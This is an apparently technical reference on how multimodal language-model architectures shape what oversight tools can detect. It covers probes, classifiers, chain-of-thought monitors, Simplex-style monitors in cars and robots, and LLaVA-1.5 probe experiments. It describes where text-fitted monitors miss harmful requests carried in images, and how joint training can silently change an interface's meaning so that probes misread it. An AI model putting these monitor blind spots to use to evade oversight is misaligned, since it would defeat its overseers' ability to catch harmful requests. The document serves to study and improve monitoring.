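# How the choice of multimodal architecture shapes what oversight tools can see

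## How images and sound enter a language model, and what oversight tools read

A multimodal language model takes in images, sound or video as well as text. Most widely used AI assistants are now multimodal, so a user can attach a photograph and ask about it, or speak instead of typing.

Developers and outside researchers oversee language models with automatic tools that flag dangerous requests, examine a model's internal state or check its written reasoning. Most of these tools were built for text. The model's architecture, meaning how its parts connect and what data each part was trained on, partly determines whether a tool still works when the dangerous part of a request is in a picture or a recording. Three designs are in use. Some models have a small adapter that connects a separate image-processing network to an already trained language model. Others have extra layers that bring image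 features into the processing of text. A growing number use a single network trained on text and images together.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in its vocabulary and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers it has learned for that token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from other positions into each vector (in most models only from earlier positions), and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

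The vectors the network computes on the way are its activations, one for each token position at each layer. The *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face, for an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 93 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, so the model computes 93 vectors of 7,168 numbers for every token.

Only the first step involves words. After that, the sequence can include any vector of the right length, wherever it came from, which makes it fairly easy to add image input to a language model.

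### One photograph, three designs

Suppose a user sends a photograph of two bottles of cleaning product with legible labels and asks, "What happens if I mix these?" The question is about eight tokens long and innocuous. If the mixture would give off a toxic gas, a reader could tell only from the photograph.

In the adapter design, the photograph first goes to an encoder, a separate network usually trained on a very large set of captioned images. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes one vector per patch. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 pixels gives a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 vectors. Because the encoder's training matched pictures with words, these vectors already reflect what kind of thing each patch shows, but the language model cannot use them until the adapter converts them. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues,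 2025), a survey of 125 models, describes the main types of adapter. LLaVA, an influential open model from 2023, uses a single linear layer, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 uses a small multilayer network. Some adapters also compress the picture into a fixed, smaller number of vectors, which saves computation but risks losing detail. Any information lost in the adapter is unavailable to the language model and to tools that read the language model.

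The 256 image tokens then join the question's tokens in the sequence. According to the same survey, developers of most such models leave the language model frozen or tune it only lightly. So the encoder was trained on captioned pictures and the language model on text, and only the adapter, plus any later tuning, has drawn on the two together. At first, all information about the bottles sits at the image positions. Attention then copies some of it into later positions. Each position can collect information only from earlier ones, so the question's positions receive information about the picture only if the question follows it.

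The cross-attention design also begins with an encoder, but its output never joins the sequence, so the photograph takes up no positions. In Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind model, a module condenses the image features, and new layers inserted between the layers of a frozen language model let each text position query them. The activations don't depend on the picture until the first added layer, after which the word vectors contain information about the bottles.

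The third design uses one network and one token stream from the start of training. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) studied a minimal version, in which a single linear layer turns each patch of pixels into a vector and the main network does everything else. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind that follows this plan. It takes in patches of 48 by 48 pixels through one matrix multiplication, with 35 million parameters in place of a 550-million-parameter encoder. It also cuts sound into 40-millisecond chunks, each containing 640 numbers at 16,000 samples a second, and projects each chunk directly into the space of the word vectors. Other models of this design, including Meta's Chameleon, convert pictures into discrete codes from a learned codebook and add the codes to the vocabulary,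 so that they can generate pictures as well as read them.

In an encoder-free model, the network's own layers must learn to process images. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the usual training method, in which the network learns to predict the next token and only text tokens count towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Training therefore improves the vectors at image positions only to the extent that later text attends to them. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that the loss of their encoder-free models on multimodal data fell slowly at first and then sharply. During the sharp drop, the share of attention going to image tokens at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.217 to 0.645. They also found that image vectors moved away from their starting values in much earlier layers than in models with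 an encoder, and concluded that the early layers had come to act as a kind of encoder. In our example, then, the first layers of an encoder-free model hold little more than coloured patches at the image positions, whereas those of an adapter model already hold something like "bottle".

Many current models combine the architecture of one design with the training of another. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) consists of an encoder, a small multilayer projector and a language model, the same parts as LLaVA-1.5. But Moonshot started from a language model trained on 15 trillion text tokens, trained the encoder on a further 1 trillion tokens, and then trained the encoder and language model together on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. It helps to ask of any model where the image vectors enter and which parts were trained on data that included images.

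### What the tools read

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers and scores it for harm. An output classifier does the same for the answer. When the classifier is itself a language model, people call it a guard model. If a user sends an image of chemical bottles and asks "What happens if I mix these?", a text-only input classifier receives only the question. Giving it the model's token sequence would not help, because in *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), an open model from Tencent, every image position has the same placeholder code whatever the picture shows. The image features replace the placeholder's vector only afterwards. An output classifier is more likely to detect harm because the answer will probably name the chemicals, but it acts only after the model has written something.

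A probe is a small classifier on the model's activations. In the commonest form it takes the vector *h* at one layer and one position (often the last token of the prompt, or an average over all of them) and computes

*s*(*h*) = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where a researcher has fitted the weights *w* and the offset *b* on examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless text prompts. A probe on the final token can pick up the bottles only if attention has carried them there by that layer. A probe that averages over all positions will, in a model with image tokens, average over 256 vectors of a sort it never met in fitting, against eight of the familiar sort. In a cross-attention model the same probe averages over words only.

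A sparse autoencoder is a network that reads the same vectors and approximates each one as a weighted sum of a few features from a learned set of many thousands. Researchers can label many of these features in words, such as "chemical hazard". If the autoencoder learned its features from text activations, it will approximate an image token's activation using those text features, and experiments have to show whether the result is meaningful.

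A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Kimi K3 always produces this reasoning and returns it in a separate field, which a monitor would read. The monitor gets information about an image only from what the model writes about it.

### Coverage, and three questions to keep apart

To compare tools across designs one needs a number. Take a tool that gives each request a score *s*, and set a threshold *t* on text alone, for instance the value that 1 in 100 harmless text prompts exceeds. The tool's coverage for a modality *M* is then

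coverage(*M*) = P(*s* > *t* | harmful, delivered by modality *M*),

the share of harmful requests arriving through *M* that the tool flags. This is a working definition for the comparisons in this reference. Statisticians would call it recall, or the true-positive rate, for one type of input at a threshold carried over from another. It needs a companion, the false-alarm rate P(*s* > *t* | harmless, delivered by modality *M*), because a tool that flags every photograph has perfect coverage and no use.

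The fixed threshold does real work here. Activations for images and for text tend to occupy different regions of activation space, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. In the simplest case an image activation equals the activation for equivalent text plus a constant displacement *g*. For a linear probe,

*s*(*h* + *g*) = *w* · *h* + *w* · *g* + *b* = *s*(*h*) + *w* · *g*,

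so every score moves by the same amount. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let harmless text score 0 on average and harmful text 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and a coverage of 75%. If *w* · *g* is −2, coverage for images falls to 9%. If it is +2, coverage rises above 99% while false alarms go from 1% to 37%. In all three cases a harmful item outscores a harmless one of the same modality 98% of the time. That last figure is the AUROC, a common summary in research papers, and it would give no hint that anything had gone wrong.

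A low coverage figure can have several causes, and distinguishing them takes different experiments. To find out whether the activations contain the information, a researcher fits a new probe on image inputs and tests whether it can separate harmful from harmless ones. To find out whether a text-fitted tool can read the information, the researcher applies the text-fitted probe to image inputs unchanged. To find out whether the model uses the information, the researcher removes or alters it and checks whether the answer changes.

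Any of these can occur without the others. Moonshot's engineers fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text alone to get it to use tools on images, and reported that the resulting model sometimes ignored the image, even though the encoder was supplying features as before. A fresh probe might have found the bottles in such a model even if its answer ignored them. The distinction also affects how much a miss matters. A probe that doesn't detect the chemicals reflects the model's state accurately if the model has also failed to recognise them, but leaves a gap in oversight if the model has recognised them.

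### Labels that clash

Papers in this field use the names for these architectures inconsistently. In older work on combining sound and video, "late fusion" meant that separate classifiers each produced a decision and a last step merged the decisions. Today the phrase mostly refers to attaching an encoder to a language model. An, Lee and colleagues, though, call LLaVA "early fusion", because the image joins before the language model begins processing, and call Flamingo "intermediate". A second survey, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), classifies LLaVA as late fusion and Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, as "mid-fusion". *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026) classifies LLaVA, Flamingo and Qwen3-VL all as late fusion.

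Papers also differ more fundamentally on whether "early" and "late" fusion describe a model's architecture or the timing of its training. Shukor and colleagues call a model "early" if it has no image encoder, and they train both their early and late models on images from the first step. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) uses "early" to mean that images are included from the start of training, and both its early and late models have a pretrained encoder. The two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about "late fusion" without contradicting each other.

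"Native" is also ambiguous. Shukor and colleagues define it most strictly, as training from scratch on all modalities at once, without a pretrained language model or encoder. The developers of the models below all use the word, or a close variant, more loosely.

| Work | Language model trained on text alone first? | Separately pretrained encoder? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | No | No | Text |
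| *Youtu-VL 2.0* | No | Yes | Text |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 31-billion model | Pretraining data include images | Yes, frozen | Text |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Yes, on 15 trillion tokens | Yes, then trained further | Text |
| An, Lu and colleagues, broadest class | Permitted | Permitted | Text, images, sound or video |

An, Lu and colleagues give the highest praise to models that both understand and produce several modalities, so "truly native" sometimes implies that a model can generate images. Below, we always use "late-fusion adapter" to mean a small trained module that feeds a separate encoder's output to an already trained language model, and we give each source's own definition of "natively multimodal".

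### Why developers have moved towards joint training

Adapters take less compute to train because they reuse a finished language model, and separate modules are easier to inspect and replace. In July 2026, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still described most vision-language models as combining a pretrained language model with a pretrained encoder. The argument for joint training is that the adapter approach may produce worse models.

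Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, on captioned images, web documents with pictures, and plain text. Some had an image encoder and some did not. Loss on held-out data fell with training compute *C* at almost the same rate in both groups, roughly as *C*^−0.049. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small budgets, trained faster and used less memory. They also needed fewer parameters, and their best size grew more slowly with compute, as *C*^0.526 compared with *C*^0.636 for models with an encoder. After fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter models without an encoder averaged 47.6% on five sets of questions about images, and those with one averaged 46.8%.

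This result contradicts the idea that an encoder is inherently better, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary practice, where the encoder and the language model are already extensively trained. A side experiment closer to this setting compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model trained on over 2 trillion text tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but might need as many as 1 trillion to catch up on text and mixed documents. All the models were small and the images were low resolution, and Shukor and colleagues leave open whether the trends hold for very large models.

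Han and colleagues, at Meta and Oxford, varied when images enter training. They trained each model on 1 trillion tokens. The first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion were text only, and the rest were half language and half vision. Models that started on images later did worse on most visual tests and on every measure of image generation. Language performance improved a little with a longer text-only phase and levelled off after 600 billion tokens. Because the total was fixed, the model with the latest start got 100 billion vision tokens and the one with the earliest got 500 billion, so some of the decline in visual results may reflect less training on images rather than the later start.

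Their follow-up removes that problem and is more directly relevant to oversight. Every model received the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after its text-only phase. The longer the text-only phase was, the weaker the activations in the feed-forward networks reserved for images, and the smaller the share of attention on image tokens, especially in the middle and deep layers. Han and colleagues use the term "vision laziness" for this pattern, in which the model relies on what its language training makes likely. Attention is only indirect evidence of use, since a model can attend to a token without using it in its answer. But the result is a reason to expect that in models first trained on images late, visual information can be present but have less influence on the answer.

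Moonshot compared early and late mixing while holding the amounts of text and image data constant. Mixing in 10% vision tokens from the start gave 65.7 on reading text in images and 45.5 on text knowledge, while waiting until 80% of training was over and then using 50% vision tokens gave 61.5 and 43.1. Liew and colleagues got more mixed results with a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens. Early mixing protected the model's text ability, but late mixing gave a lower loss on captions. That advantage shrank from 0.159 to 0.095 as the models grew from 300 million to 1 billion parameters, and it brought no consistent gain on visual benchmarks. Their finding that delay harms language seems to contradict Han and colleagues, who found a slight benefit. The difference in data budgets explains much of the discrepancy. In the Meta experiment, a later start meant more text overall, whereas in Liew and colleagues'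 experiment it left the quantity of text unchanged and concentrated the captions at the end.

The evidence for removing the encoder altogether is thinner. Chen and colleagues found that encoder-free models needed more compute to reach the same multimodal loss at every scale they measured. By extrapolating, they predict that encoder-free models will catch up at about 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the compute they estimate went into Kimi K2.5. For captioning, screenshots and text in images, encoder-free models catch up much later.

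None of these teams set out to study oversight, and their results are mixed on whether a probe fitted to text would also work on images. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that visual and language data help each other in joint training, so the two might share concepts that such a probe could read in either modality. But joint training also encourages separate processing of text and images. In one of the experiments by Han and colleagues, on deliberately simple data, sharing all weights between text and images made language prediction worse than training on text alone, and giving each modality its own feed-forward networks made it better. In Shukor and colleagues' sparse models, which learned how to assign tokens to sub-networks, text and images were routed more separately in the early and final layers than in the middle. If a text-fitted probe works on images anywhere in such a model,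 it seems most likely to do so in the middle layers. This is a guess, though, because routing patterns don't show whether the model represents "toxic" in the same direction for a word and for a picture of a bottle.

Researchers can test the question on open models of every kind. LLaVA-1.5 is the standard example of an adapter on a text-trained language model, and Qwen3-VL is a more recent relative. The best-known open model that uses cross-attention is Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, from 2024. The newer large releases mostly keep an encoder and include images in pretraining. *Youtu-VL 2.0* lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as examples, and adds that Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch by next-token prediction. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder, while Emu3.5 and LongCat-Next use discrete image codes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how images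 and sound enter their leading closed models. Outsiders can measure those models' answers but cannot access their activations to fit a probe.

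## Self-driving cars and robots: separate modules or one trained network

In a model with an adapter, the encoder passes what it has computed about an image to the language model at a single interface. This interface seems a natural place for a monitor, though how well a monitor works there depends on what crosses the interface and whether the monitor can read it. Engineers debated how to divide complex systems long before language models existed, and makers of self-driving cars and robots have since built machines for similar jobs with very different interfaces.

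### The engineering case for modules

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) argued that most complex systems in nature and society are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of parts with strong interactions inside each part and weak interactions between parts. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends only on their aggregate behavior, such as an average.

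Simon's example is a well-insulated building. Thick walls divide it into rooms, thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, and every cubicle has a thermometer. If all cubicles have the same heat capacity, the temperature of cubicle *i* changes as

d*T*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ (*T*ⱼ − *T*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢⱼ is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Take two rooms of two cubicles each, joined by one stretch of wall, with invented rates of 1 per hour inside a room and 0.01 per hour through the wall. A temperature difference inside a room then halves in about 20 minutes, and a difference between the rooms in about three days. Once each room has settled, Simon pointed out, one thermometer per room describes the whole building and the others are superfluous.

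This is somewhat encouraging for oversight, because one reading per module is enough if the links between modules are weak and the module has settled. Before it settles, a single reading can miss a change that has just started elsewhere in the module. The design of a neural network also doesn't guarantee weak links. In a language model, attention lets each position draw on every earlier one at every layer. Simon also allowed that complex systems without this structure may exist but largely escape observation because people cannot understand them.

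Boundaries also make a system easier to test. Simon describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Finding the combination by trial and error takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only 500 if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting. Tests of separate modules work like the clicks, because engineers can get one part right before they go on to the next. A test of the finished system gives a single result for all the parts together.

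David Parnas (1972) addressed a question Simon had not discussed, which is where a designer should put the boundaries between modules. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. In the first design, each processing step is a module, and each module reads tables that earlier ones left in memory. In the second, each module hides one design decision. Only one module stores the lines, and the others call its functions, for instance to get the third character of the second word of line 40. If the programmers change how they pack characters into memory, they have to rewrite every module of the first design but only one of the second.

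A monitor that used those functions would still work after the same change, while one that read the tables directly would break. But Parnas wanted each interface to "reveal as little as possible about its inner workings", and criticised the second design for fixing the order of the rotations, which other modules did not need. Those inner workings may be exactly what an overseer wants to see. Parnas also noted that the two designs could produce identical running programs, since the boundaries exist for the people who write and change the code. So a boundary on a diagram does not always correspond to a place to attach a monitor in the running system.

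Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, worked on a harder case, in which nobody can verify the complex part. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the solution with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove anything about a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. When the fast program finishes, the component checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

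There is often no way to tell whether a controller's command is the right one, so Sha's Simplex architecture checks whether the system could still recover after the command. A monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's command would lead to, and accepts the command if a simple, verified controller could still keep the system stable from there. Otherwise, it rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

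A Simplex monitor works without reading anything inside the complex component, but it needs an output in a form it can check, a definition of safety simple enough to verify, and a fallback that acts in time and that the complex component cannot corrupt. For a language model, the obvious fallback is to refuse. But there is no equivalent of *S*, because no one can write down the set of safe answers in a form that a simple program could check, so guard models are themselves language models.

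### Object lists and steering commands

Traditional software for a self-driving car is a pipeline of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path. This is closer to the design Parnas rejected than to the one he favoured, because each module is a processing step and all of them share a data format. The shared format is convenient for a monitor.

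Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 15²/(2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres to stop. The object list contains a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead in the same lane. The planner proposes to continue for one second and then brake, so the car would need 34 metres to stop. A few lines of code can compare the two distances and reject the plan. If the car hits the lorry anyway, engineers can check the log to see whether the perception module failed to detect it, the prediction module predicted that it would drive off, or the planner failed to account for it.

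The check relies on the list, so if perception misses the lorry, the same plan passes. To catch that error, the monitor needs independent evidence, such as raw readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

When one network replaces a pipeline of separate modules and maps camera images directly to steering and braking, the monitor receives only a steering angle and a brake pressure. It can check that both are within the car's mechanical limits, but it would need its own perception system to detect whether anything is in the way. The network may well represent an obstacle, such as a lorry, internally, but nobody has specified where, so an overseer would have to fit a probe to look for it.

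A network trained end to end can still have a readable output. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes EMMA, a research model from the robotaxi company Waymo. EMMA takes in camera images and text and produces waypoints, the future positions the car should pass through. A monitor can compare waypoints with a map or with another system's object list, which it could not easily do with a steering angle.

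### How Waymo and Tesla chose

Waymo's deployed system falls between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two encoders. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini and then on driving data, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The components exchange learned embeddings, which are vectors with no meaning assigned in advance, and training signals pass through the whole model. But the model also produces what Waymo calls "materialized structured representations", such as objects and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these to check the car's behaviour while it drives, to run simulations, and to provide feedback in training.

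In a strict pipeline, the planner receives only the object list, so anything missing from the list cannot affect the path. In Waymo's model, the decoder receives embeddings as well as these structured outputs. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. A monitor that checked only positions and lanes would find no reason for the turn. The embeddings make the car safer in this case, but they could also carry an error that would not show up in the object list.

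Waymo also runs a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer blocks paths that break physical limits or traffic laws. It resembles Simplex, but the company calls it "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) among its techniques, so it is not the simple, provable component that Sha had in mind. According to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha's original 2001 paper on the idea, a simple, dependable core matters most for reliability, and merely adding a different second system can make things better or worse. A learned validator may well catch many errors, but trust in it has to rest on testing, as does trust in the model it checks.

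In the same 2026 post, Waymo rejects both extremes. It writes that its early collection of specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, became impossible to maintain, and that a pure end-to-end network makes it hard to understand how it makes decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

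Tesla has moved towards a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a hand-written planner needs a rule for how long to hold up the traffic behind to give a cyclist more room. A network can learn this trade-off from examples of driving. Wayve, a British developer, also trains one network for the whole task and argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities.

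Elluswamy's remark is probably the better evidence that modules help oversight, because it comes from a developer who gave them up. Waymo has a commercial interest in its position, as Axios points out, since strict safety standards favour the company with the longest record. By late 2025, Waymo reported fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. But that figure covers the whole system, including lidar, radar, detailed maps and the validation layer. Waymo gives no comparison with the same car without its structured outputs, so we can't tell from the record how much they contribute.

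### Two robots with a slow model and a fast one

Waymo's vision-language model is too slow for real-time control, so a faster part of the system handles immediate reactions. Robot developers have the same problem and often solve it by having a large, slow model direct a small, fast one. Two developers have made opposite choices about how the two models communicate.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes an "orchestrator" that plans and sends instructions in ordinary language to an action model, which moves the robot. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator can look up the weather and the travel itinerary, then send an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model divides this into movements of a few seconds, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. In its "thinking" mode, it writes out these steps before it acts, sometimes including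 the direction the gripper should move.

Humanoid robots from the company Figure divide the work in a similar way. Figure's *Helix* describes a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that runs 7 to 9 times a second and an 80-million-parameter model that controls the upper body 200 times a second. The large model condenses the scene and the spoken or typed command into a single vector of continuous numbers, and the small model uses the latest vector for the next 22 to 29 movements. Figure trained the two together, passing the error in the robot's movements back through the vector into the large model, which learned to send whatever helps the small one move the robot correctly.

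Both robots therefore have a boundary between deciding what to do and doing it. In the DeepMind system, an ordinary text classifier could check every instruction and a person could read the log afterwards, but in Helix the classifier would have no text to check. Helix's small model outputs a readable number estimating how much of the task is complete, but this number doesn't show which task the robot is doing.

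An overseer could try to fit a probe to Helix's vector. The labels should be easy to get, because Figure already had a vision-language model look at video clips of robots and write the instruction that would have produced each movement. Those instructions, paired with recorded vectors, would form the training set. The probe could detect only the distinctions its builders had thought to label, whereas an overseer with a log of written instructions can use it to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the robot was running.

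DeepMind's own analysis of failures shows that a readable boundary helps locate where a failure occurred. The team ran eight long tasks on two kinds of robot, once with its specialised orchestrator and once with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and assigned each failure to a stage.

| Stage at fault | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Specialised orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
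| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Without the written instructions, it would be hard to tell whether a robot had received the wrong instruction or had failed to carry out the right one. The stages are not fully separate, though. Failed movements fell from 13% to 9% even though both systems used the same action model. Perhaps the better orchestrator gave instructions that were easier to carry out, or the difference is chance.

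Oversight tools that read only text can also miss dangers that the written instructions leave out. An orchestrator might send "pour the green bottle into the bucket". If the green bottle holds drain cleaner and the bucket holds bleach, the instruction is dangerous, but only the camera shows this. The action model has its own view of the scene, so it can act on things the instruction doesn't mention.

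Both companies have since released new systems. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the Gemini Robotics 2 family. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the family's reasoning model as handing movement over to "any given" lower-level action model, which implies that different action models can share an interface. According to RoboHorizon's *Figure's Helix 02 Ditches Code for a Brain* (2026), Figure's newer design adds a third layer below the other two, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion. The original pair is still easier to compare, because both developers explain exactly what passes between their models.

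### What interfaces cost

Developers who prefer a single network have good arguments. The simplest is that an interface between modules discards information. A list of objects with positions and speeds has no entry for a police officer's hand signals unless someone added one. Waymo itself makes this argument when it recommends letting data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

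A strict pipeline loses information because it passes the planner only a list, but this also means that a monitor who reads the list has seen everything the planner had to work with. A wider interface lets the system perform better but weakens that guarantee. Waymo's compromise seems sensible for a car, but its list describes the scene without fully accounting for what the decoder used.

Errors can also accumulate. If three stages each work 95% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the whole pipeline works 86% of the time. The effect grows with the number of steps. One of DeepMind's tasks has nine steps, and a robot that failed each step 22% of the time, independently and without retries, would complete all nine only 11% of the time. Training the stages together helps because it can use errors in the final result to correct the early stages as well as the late ones.

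Real systems do better than this arithmetic suggests because they can recover from errors. In one of DeepMind's demonstrations, a water bottle slipped out of a robot's right hand, and the next written step was to pick it up with the left. The DeepMind team also found that having the action model write out its steps raised its scores on multi-step tasks. The team's explanation is that turning a complex request into simple phrases, and those phrases into movements, is easier than going straight from request to movement. So an intermediate stage in words doesn't have to reduce performance. But this stage is inside one model, and the part that produces movements still has the camera images, so the result does not show that a strict boundary would do as well.

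The objection that matters most for language models is harder to see from outside. When two parts train together, the meaning of the signal between them can change while its format stays the same. Suppose the slow model sends a vector *z*, and the fast model begins by multiplying it by a matrix *P*. (Helix does something like this when it projects the vector into the small model's token space.) Take any invertible matrix *R*. If training changes the signal to *Rz* and the matrix to *PR*⁻¹, then

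(*PR*⁻¹)(*Rz*) = *Pz*,

and the robot moves exactly as before. The training error is the same too, so nothing in training favours one version over the other. A probe fitted to the old signal computed *w* · *z* + *b*. It now computes *w* · *Rz* + *b*, which may be unrelated to what it used to measure. In the simplest case, *R* flips the sign of one number in the vector. If a positive value used to mean "grasp" and the probe relied on it, the probe now reports a grasp when the robot is letting go.

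The algebra shows that such a change is possible, but not how common it is. A short training run that starts from a finished model changes its weights only a little, and may leave the signal almost as it was. Developers can also train the model to keep the signal's meaning stable. Waymo can compare an object's stated position with its actual position, and if training continues to penalise the difference, "40 metres ahead" will still mean 40 metres ahead. Words have weaker protection of this kind, because both models learned them from human writing. Two models trained together only to succeed at a task could still come to use an ordinary phrase with a meaning that no human reader would guess.

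### Three conditions to test on language models

A monitor at an interface can work if all the relevant information passes through it, the monitor can read the format, and later training does not change what the signal means. The cars and robots meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Design | Does everything cross the interface? | Can a monitor read it? | What fixes the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
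| Strict driving pipeline | Yes, the planner receives only the list | Yes | Comparison with real objects |
| Waymo's model | No, embeddings bypass the object list | The list, but not the embeddings | For the list, comparison with real objects |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | No, the action model also has camera images | Yes | Ordinary usage of words |
| Helix | No, the small model also has camera images | Only with a fitted probe | Nothing outside the joint training |

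If *x* is the input, *z* is what crosses the interface and *y* is the output, the first condition is that P(*y* | *x*, *z*) = P(*y* | *z*), meaning that once *z* is known, knowing *x* does not help predict *y*. Researchers can test this by substitution. They show a model a photograph of two bottles of fruit juice, ask what happens if the contents are mixed, and replace *z* with the value recorded from a photograph of two cleaning products. If the answer is about toxic gas, the information came through *z*, but if it is still about juice, some of the information took another route. An adapter should pass this test for pictures, because the language model has no other access to them. A cross-attention design lets image features in at many layers, so no single layer is the interface. Models trained on images and text from the start may have no designed interface, although the token that marks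 the end of an image is a candidate for one.

For the second condition, researchers measure the coverage and false alarms of a tool fitted on text when it is applied to the signal that images produce. If the tool does badly, a new probe fitted on images can show whether the information is there in another format. If that probe also fails, the encoder may have lost the information before it reached the interface, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

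The third condition requires taking the same measurement before and after further training, with the tool and threshold unchanged. Language model developers often train parts separately and then together, as Moonshot did with the encoder and language model of Kimi K2.5, and most models are fine-tuned further before release. A monitor fitted before those stages could stop working without any visible sign, because it would still produce scores and the model's answers could be just as good as before. To detect this failure, an overseer has to keep a set of labelled harmful and harmless images and rerun the monitor on them after every update.

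## LLaVA-1.5: safety probes trained on text and tested on images

The second condition is that a monitor fitted on text can detect the signal an image produces. This is easiest to test on a model with an adapter, such as LLaVA-1.5. Its language model, Vicuna, already refused many harmful requests. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 has 7 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card, so several research groups have fitted safety probes to it. Their results conflict in places, partly because the groups used different test prompts and reported different measures.

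### A probe on every attention head

An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each collect different information from earlier positions. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all. In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate probe to each head's output at the last token of the prompt. The probes were small neural networks with two hidden layers, so they could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss.

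The training prompts came from a set of 1,336 text prompts, roughly half of them harmful. A second text set combined 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection with 500 harmful requests from the SafeBench benchmark. On this set, about 85% of the heads stayed above 80% accuracy. When Li and colleagues applied the same probes to 1,000 prompts that included images, the accuracy of nearly all heads fell to about chance. Training on the second text set and testing on the first gave similar results.

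SafeBench provides a useful control because it contains each of its 500 requests in a text version and an image version. Li and colleagues used the text versions in the second text set and the image versions in the image set. Each picture shows the harmful request above an empty numbered list, and the accompanying text only asks the model to fill in the list. Half of the image set therefore covered topics that the probes had handled well as text.

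However, the text test was fairly easy. All the harmless prompts in the second set came from Alpaca, which was also the largest source of harmless prompts in the first set. A probe could do well by recognising the style of Alpaca instructions without detecting harm.

### What the image set contained

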